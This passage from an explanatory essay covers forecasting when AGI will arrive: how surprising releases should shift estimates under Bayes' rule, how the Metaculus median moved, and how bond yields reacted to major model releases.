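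How good the record looks also depends on which predictions people score. A website that collects the most prominent claims will contain many failures, because confident and extreme claims attract attention. People who mainly score benchmark predictions will find AI ahead of schedule, because companies train their models to do well on benchmarks and researchers retire the ones that models have mastered. Questions about dates make forecasters look too cautious at first, as with the 2022 milestones, because people can score milestones that arrive early long before those that arrive late.

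### What short-range accuracy shows about AGI dates

The evidence that people who best predicted the last few years of AI progress can be trusted on AGI is weak. According to Epoch AI, people in the AI Digest survey who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 benchmarks as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

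One reason is that people who agree about benchmark scores can disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, whose timelines differ by decades largely because Erdil thinks high scores are weaker evidence that AGI is close than Lifland does. Another year of benchmark results can't settle that disagreement. Results on real work could do more to settle it, but the forecasters in these studies predicted real-world effects less well than they predicted scores.

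Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the much nearer future. A 2015 study found that they judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI also seems to be a hard subject for forecasters. Alexander reports that Metaculus users beat a simple statistical rule on AI questions, but by less than they did across all questions (a gain of 0.88 in their score, compared with 1.25).

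The 2022 superforecasters' answers about AGI were not consistent either. They gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a lower chance, 13%, of AGI by 2070. The later question used a stricter definition, based on AI replacing human labor cheaply. They also spent much less effort on it and earned nothing for accuracy.

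The tournament's next AGI question will be settled in 2030, when the organizers check whether Bostrom has said that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI specialists who answered gave it 9%. If he has said so, that would be strong evidence in the specialists' favor, because they thought it nine times as likely. If he hasn't, that would be very weak evidence for the superforecasters, because they gave that outcome 99% and the specialists gave it 91%.

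AI may soon provide better evidence about long-range forecasting. Developers can give an AI only the information available on some past date, ask it what happened next, and score the answer immediately. They can't do this with a person who remembers what happened. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, which casts some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about AI and forecasting.

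It is still unclear how far this skill extends. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Most useful questions about AGI are conditional, and because AGI has never arrived before, there is no past case to test the answers against.

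## How far a surprise should move a forecast

When companies released AI products that were better than expected, many forecasters had to decide how much earlier to expect AGI. Hardly changing a forecast ignores evidence, but moving it by decades may give a single product too much weight. Forecasters can use probability theory to calculate the right change if they can say how likely the surprise was under different views of AI progress.

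### Bayes' rule and a striking release

Suppose a forecaster does not know whether AI progress is fast or slow. She gives a 20% chance to a fast world, where AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2040, and an 80% chance to a slow world, where it has a 10% chance. Her overall forecast for AGI by 2040 is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10%, or 22%.

A company then releases a striking new model. She thinks a release this good had a 60% chance of appearing by now in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow one. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the fast world:

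P(fast | release) = P(release | fast) × P(fast) / P(release)

The overall chance of the release was 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%, or 28%. The fast world accounts for 12 of those 28 points, so seeing the release raises its probability from 20% to about 43%, and her forecast for AGI by 2040 from 22% to about 36%. Without the release, the probability of the fast world would have fallen to about 11% and her forecast to about 17%.

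How much her forecast should change depends on how much more likely the release was in the fast world than in the slow one. In this example, it was three times as likely. How impressive the release looks matters only if it affects this ratio. If the release offers only a better interface, which companies would be equally likely to build in either world, her forecast should not change.

| How much likelier the release was in the fast world | Chance of the fast world afterward | Chance of AGI by 2040 |
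|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 20% | 22% |
| 1.5 times | 27% | 26% |
| 3 times | 43% | 36% |
| 10 times | 71% | 53% |

No release can raise her forecast above 70%, because that is her forecast even if she is certain that progress is fast. If it rises to 80%, she must have changed her mind about something else, such as how much work AGI still requires if progress is fast.

A modest change in probability can also produce a large change in the median date. If the hazard rate is constant from the end of 2022, raising the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 from 22% to 36% moves the median from about 50 years after the start date to about 28.

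A second release that was also three times as likely in the fast world would take her to 52%, and a third to 62%. But she should count each release fully only if it would still be three times as likely in the fast world once she knew about the others. OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT and used much of the same research for both. Someone who had already concluded from ChatGPT that OpenAI's methods worked well should have found GPT-4 less surprising.

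### When revisions are predictable

Before the forecaster knows whether the release will appear, she has a 28% chance of moving to a forecast of 36% and a 72% chance of moving to 17%. Using unrounded figures, the average is 22%, the same as her starting forecast. Whatever evidence she might see, the average of her possible new forecasts should equal her current one. If she expects next year's models to raise her forecast on average, her current forecast is too low, and she should raise it now.

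A good forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of her next revision, though people often conclude that she can't. Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that only the average of her possible new forecasts, weighted by probability, has to match her current one. The forecaster above will probably move her date slightly later, but she has a smaller chance of moving it much earlier.

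Carlsmith is writing about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but his reasoning also applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In one of his examples, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so after one mile. Their risk of death is 8% now, and it will probably rise to 10% after one mile, because there will probably be no sign.

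A forecaster should see at most a 1/x chance that their probability for an event will ever grow to x times its present size. For example, someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 5% chance should be at least 90% sure that their forecast will never reach 50%. If they saw a 20% chance of it reaching 50%, that possibility alone would add 10 percentage points to the average of their possible future forecasts, which should equal their current 5%.

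A commenter on the essay applies the same limit to forecasts that swing back and forth. A forecast of 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and a forecast of 30% has at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. One round trip is therefore unsurprising, but ten in a row have less than a 0.5% chance. A forecaster who keeps moving between the same two numbers is probably reacting to noise.

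Carlsmith thinks he has broken these rules himself. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he first used one of the new models around the time of ChatGPT. In 2021 he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterward he more than doubled it. When he made the first estimate, he should have thought such a large increase less than 50% likely, and he doubts that he saw enough new evidence to justify it. His explanation is that people can accept a prediction intellectually without feeling that it is real until they see it come true.

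This mistake could cost money. In Carlsmith's example, someone thinks the chance of catastrophe will be only 20% even if GPT-6 is frighteningly capable. They agree that if GPT-6 turns out that way, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. When they see the model, they put the chance at 50%, so the ticket is worth $50 to them, but they still have to sell it for $30. Carlsmith advises imagining such models vividly beforehand and changing the forecast then. He also warns against staying near an old number just to look consistent, since that number may have been wrong.

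A long run of revisions toward earlier dates therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a forecaster is reacting too little each time. In the example with three striking releases, the forecaster moves from 22% to 36%, then 52%, then 62%. Each step is exactly the right size, yet she looks like someone who keeps underestimating AI. She had about a 5% chance of seeing three such releases in a row, so this would happen to some careful forecasters by luck. Those forecasters would also tend to revise their forecasts in the same direction at the same time, because they would all be watching the same releases.

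Another commenter notes that economists have debated similar runs in financial markets' expectations of interest rates. When the process being forecast shifts slowly, even good forecasters can miss in the same direction for a while. A better test is whether one revision predicts the next across many forecasters and periods. If people who move their forecasts earlier usually move them earlier again, they are moving too little each time.

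### How Metaculus's date moved

Metaculus has the longest frequently updated record of AGI forecasts. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* lists the four tests in Metaculus's question, all of which a single system must pass. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to tell it from a person, assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, average 90% on a large set of exam questions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

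| When | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| April 2022 | 2036 |
| 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT | 2040 |
| 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4 | About 2033 |
| Early 2026 | August 2032 |

The October 2022 figure comes from Hadshar, the March 2023 figure from Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), and the latest figure from Longterm Wiki's copy of the question page.

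The median's largest move toward an earlier date, 11 years in about six months, came before ChatGPT was released. People at the time attributed it to a cluster of new research papers. About half a year after that move, the median had shifted four years in the other direction. It then moved about seven years earlier over the five months in which both ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, but we can't tell from these readings how much of that was due to each. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published after GPT-4, gives a slightly earlier date of October 2031.

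The Decoder also reports that the date had been mid-2057 a year earlier, which would make the shift about 25 years. That figure is probably a mistake, because other people recorded readings of 2036 and 2040 during 2022.

A separate Metaculus question asks whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that the forecast probability rose steeply between January and June 2022 and again after ChatGPT. By the fall of 2023 it was consistently above 95%. The first rise also suggests that opinion had begun to shift well before most of the public had heard of language models.

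In early 2026 Metaculus's users expected AGI at about the same time as they had in August 2020, even though more than five years without AGI would normally push the median later. In 2020 the median was 12 years away, which corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 6% a year. In early 2026 it was about six and a half years away, which corresponds to about 10% a year. So people did come to expect faster progress, and most of that change came from keeping roughly the same date as the years passed.

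How much ChatGPT should have moved this date depends on the robot test, which requires a robot to assemble a model Ferrari. A chatbot is good evidence about the conversation, exam and programming tests, but little evidence about the robot test. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to pass those three tests in 2035 and the robot test in 2040. If ChatGPT persuades him that AI will pass the three in 2028, his date for AGI should still be 2040. A seven-year shift makes sense only if many forecasters had thought language or programming was the bottleneck, or took ChatGPT as a sign that robotics would speed up too.

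Small shifts in Metaculus forecasts may not mean much. At one point its users expected a weaker form of AGI in April 2026 and the full version in January 2031, a gap of 57 months, but the median answer to a separate question about the gap was about 26 months. Different people may have answered each question, and the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. Still, an inconsistency of about two and a half years makes it hard to read much into a one-year shift.

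The platform's record on AI is also weak. A commenter on Leong's post compared Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On AI questions, the community's forecasts scored 0.24 six months ahead and slightly worse than 0.25 a year ahead, though these figures cover only 21 and 13 questions respectively. Metaculus's own method of weighting its users did much better, at about 0.12 and 0.11.

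Leong wondered whether the new dates were the fire alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never come. Two days later, the blogger titotal replied that there would be no AGI within ten years, and that an AI bubble would form and then deflate. Leong and titotal had seen the same releases, but someone who thinks impressive chatbots were likely even if AGI is far off has little reason to change their forecast after seeing one.

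### Changed minds and new participants

A group's median forecast can change because new people join, even if nobody changes their mind. In about a month around the April 2022 shift, the number of people forecasting on Metaculus's AGI question grew from 284 to 354. If all 70 newcomers gave dates earlier than the old median and nobody else changed their forecast, the median could move as far as the old 38th percentile, which is the date given by the 107th of the original 284 people. When forecasts range over decades, that can be a difference of several years.

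Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, which makes newcomers more influential. Roughly √n new forecasts are enough to change the community's answer substantially on a question with n participants, or about 17 forecasts for 298 participants. Newcomers can bring information, but they may have come because of the excitement and know no more than existing participants.

Repeated forecasts from the same people are better evidence of changed minds. Samotsvety (2023), a group of successful forecasters, made new estimates on 21 January 2023, after ChatGPT but before GPT-4. It defined AGI as a system that can pass a demanding Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. According to Hadshar, the group gave this a 31% chance by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. 80,000 Hours reports that the new estimates put AGI considerably earlier than the group's 2022 forecasts did.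 ChatGPT was probably part of the reason, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of other events in between.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, a post from April 2026, tracks people who had given at least two dated forecasts with a range of uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their forecasts to earlier dates. In 2025, everyone who changed their forecast except Benjamin Todd moved it later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Dario Amodei. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

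The post covers a small and selected group, and its author had to treat rather different definitions as equivalent, including one that covered only coding. Still, it shows that individuals changed their minds in both directions. The author sees these past changes as a reason to expect more moves toward earlier dates. That rule would have failed at the start of 2025, because forecasts had mostly moved earlier for two years but then moved later that year.

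People can also disagree about how surprising a release is because their earlier forecasts differed. A month before ChatGPT, Metaculus's median was 2040, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 2060 for a version of advanced AI that should have been easier to build because it left out some of Metaculus's tests. If both dates were based on how quickly language models would improve, ChatGPT should have surprised someone who expected 2060 more than someone who expected 2040.

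### What happened to bond yields

Financial markets offer another way to measure reactions, because investors have money at stake. Government bonds are useful for this because their payments, unlike the returns on Nvidia's shares, do not depend on the profits of companies that sell to AI developers. A bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys it now and holds it until it is repaid.

If investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, they have less reason to save, and bonds have to offer higher yields to attract them. The same is true if investors expect AI to kill everyone. The simplest theory therefore predicts that yields will usually rise when AI that could transform the world looks closer, although uncertainty about the future pushes yields down by making people save more.

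Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They compared US government bond yields up to 30 trading days before and after each date. Yields fell on average, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and were still lower about six weeks later.

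To see whether this could be due to chance, the economists repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. They also corrected for having tested many kinds of bonds. With windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release, chance would produce a change as large as the real one about 4% of the time. With 30-day windows, it would do so about 13% of the time, too often to rule out chance.

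Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where Metaculus's AGI date moved earlier, but not around the 13 where it moved later. In the shorter windows, larger moves toward an earlier date also tended to go with larger falls in yields, with correlations of up to 0.6. This pattern largely disappeared in the longer windows.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) looked at 47 releases, 24 of closed models and 23 of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. Across all the releases, the two effects roughly cancelled out. He found no meaningful difference between releases after which AGI forecasts moved earlier and those after which they moved later.

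The studies reach different conclusions about whether yields track AGI forecasts, which may be partly because their samples differ. Andrews and Farboodi's main list contains only closed models. When they added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose leading models were open, yields still fell around releases that moved the AGI date earlier, but the result was less certain. Björkegren's estimates also suggest that, among closed models, yields fell further when the AGI date moved earlier, though he calls these estimates extremely imprecise.

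Neither study has much data. Sixteen of Andrews and Farboodi's 30 dates are in 2025, and their 30-day windows overlap, so an average trading day falls inside more than two windows. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse moved bond markets for reasons unrelated to AI. Removing any one date changes the results little, but removing certain sets of two or three dates makes the results statistically insignificant.

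Even if the effect is real, its meaning is unclear. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, an average release lowered either investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (catastrophe or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points respectively, which Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge is surprisingly large.

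They discuss other reasons yields might fall while investors become more optimistic about AI. The gains from AI might go mostly to rich people, who save more of their money and buy bonds with it. Faster growth might also make the US government more likely to repay its debts, but the price of insurance against a US default hardly changed around the releases. Yields could fall whether investors expect more or less from AI, so the fall can't be converted into a date for AGI.

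The timing is easier to interpret. Around the releases that moved AGI forecasts earlier, yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. If investors were reacting to AI at all, some of the news had reached them before launch day. Some outsiders do see models in advance, such as METR, which had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

### Reactions to later releases

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. A week later Nvidia's market value fell by a record $589 billion, according to a news report that Björkegren cites, as investors questioned how much AI companies needed to spend. If companies can build good AI with fewer chips, AGI might arrive sooner, so the fall in Nvidia's share price isn't evidence that investors expected AGI later.

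The reaction was also late. DeepSeek had released a preview, R1-Lite, two months earlier, and the general model it used to build R1 had come out in December. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024. R1 was strong evidence that a Chinese company could stay close behind the leaders and release its model for free, but much weaker evidence about how capable the best models had become.

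GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, disappointed many people, who had waited almost two and a half years since GPT-4 and expected a similar leap. But OpenAI had released its reasoning models in the meantime, so users had already seen much of the improvement. Björkegren notes that information about how much better GPT-5 would be had also been leaking for months. Many people judged progress by the last few months of improvement and concluded that it had slowed. People had made the opposite mistake with ChatGPT, when they took two years of progress for a sudden jump.

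It was reasonable for anyone who had really expected a leap to move their forecast somewhat later. In the worked example, the forecaster drops from 22% to 17% when no striking release appears. A person who moves their forecast earlier after every impressive model has to be willing to move it later after a weak one. Carlsmith recalls someone saying that they would accept evidence as a reason to worry about AI but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort, and he objects that evidence doesn't work that way.

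GPT-5 was a misleading sign, though, that progress had stalled. METR's time horizon grew from about two hours for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 six months later, although METR had changed its set of tasks in between. Someone who had followed the time horizons instead of the public mood would have had little reason to expect a slowdown.

Opinion shifted again in early 2026 as coding agents improved. Kokotajlo revised his forecast partly because of his impression of Opus 4.6. Impressions are weaker evidence than measured horizons, because a new model feels most impressive in its first few weeks. But a forecaster who uses a model can notice things that tests miss, such as whether an agent catches its own mistakes on a long job. These observations deserve more weight if the forecaster wrote down beforehand what a good agent would have to do.

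### What to ask after a surprise

A forecaster should first work out what was new about a surprise. The modest improvement in ability was the only direct evidence ChatGPT gave about the pace of AI research. Demand for it mattered because it brought in money, and a forecaster who had already allowed for that money should not count it again when it pays for the next model.

It also helps to find out who already knew what the AI could do. Developers who had used GPT-3.5 had less to learn from ChatGPT than the public did. Someone who was amazed by ChatGPT in December 2022 could have guessed, correctly, that OpenAI already had a better model. Part of the right response to a surprise may be to stop assuming that public products show the current limit of AI.

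How far a surprise should move a forecast also depends on what people had forecast, and why. The researchers who in mid-2022 expected several of ChatGPT's abilities to take four to ten years had good reason to change their forecasts. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had much less reason to change theirs at the end of 2025, because their forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research had mostly been right. According to Epoch AI, 90% of them already expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040.

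Sometimes a forecast is wrong because of one bad number. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay recalls an argument from around 2018 to 2021 based on OpenAI's estimate that the computing used in training was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so growth would have to stop and AI would probably stall. The doubling time turned out to be more like six to ten months, which left far more room for growth. Someone who had believed the argument should have recalculated their forecast date with the corrected doubling time. The date might have moved by more or less than the excitement over a new chatbot suggested.

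These estimates are easier to make before a release than after it. Once people have seen a model, some decide that it was obviously coming and others that nobody could have imagined it, and either belief distorts the ratio used in Bayes' rule. A forecaster who wrote down beforehand "60% if progress is fast, 20% if it is slow" has already committed to tripling the odds of fast progress if the release happens.
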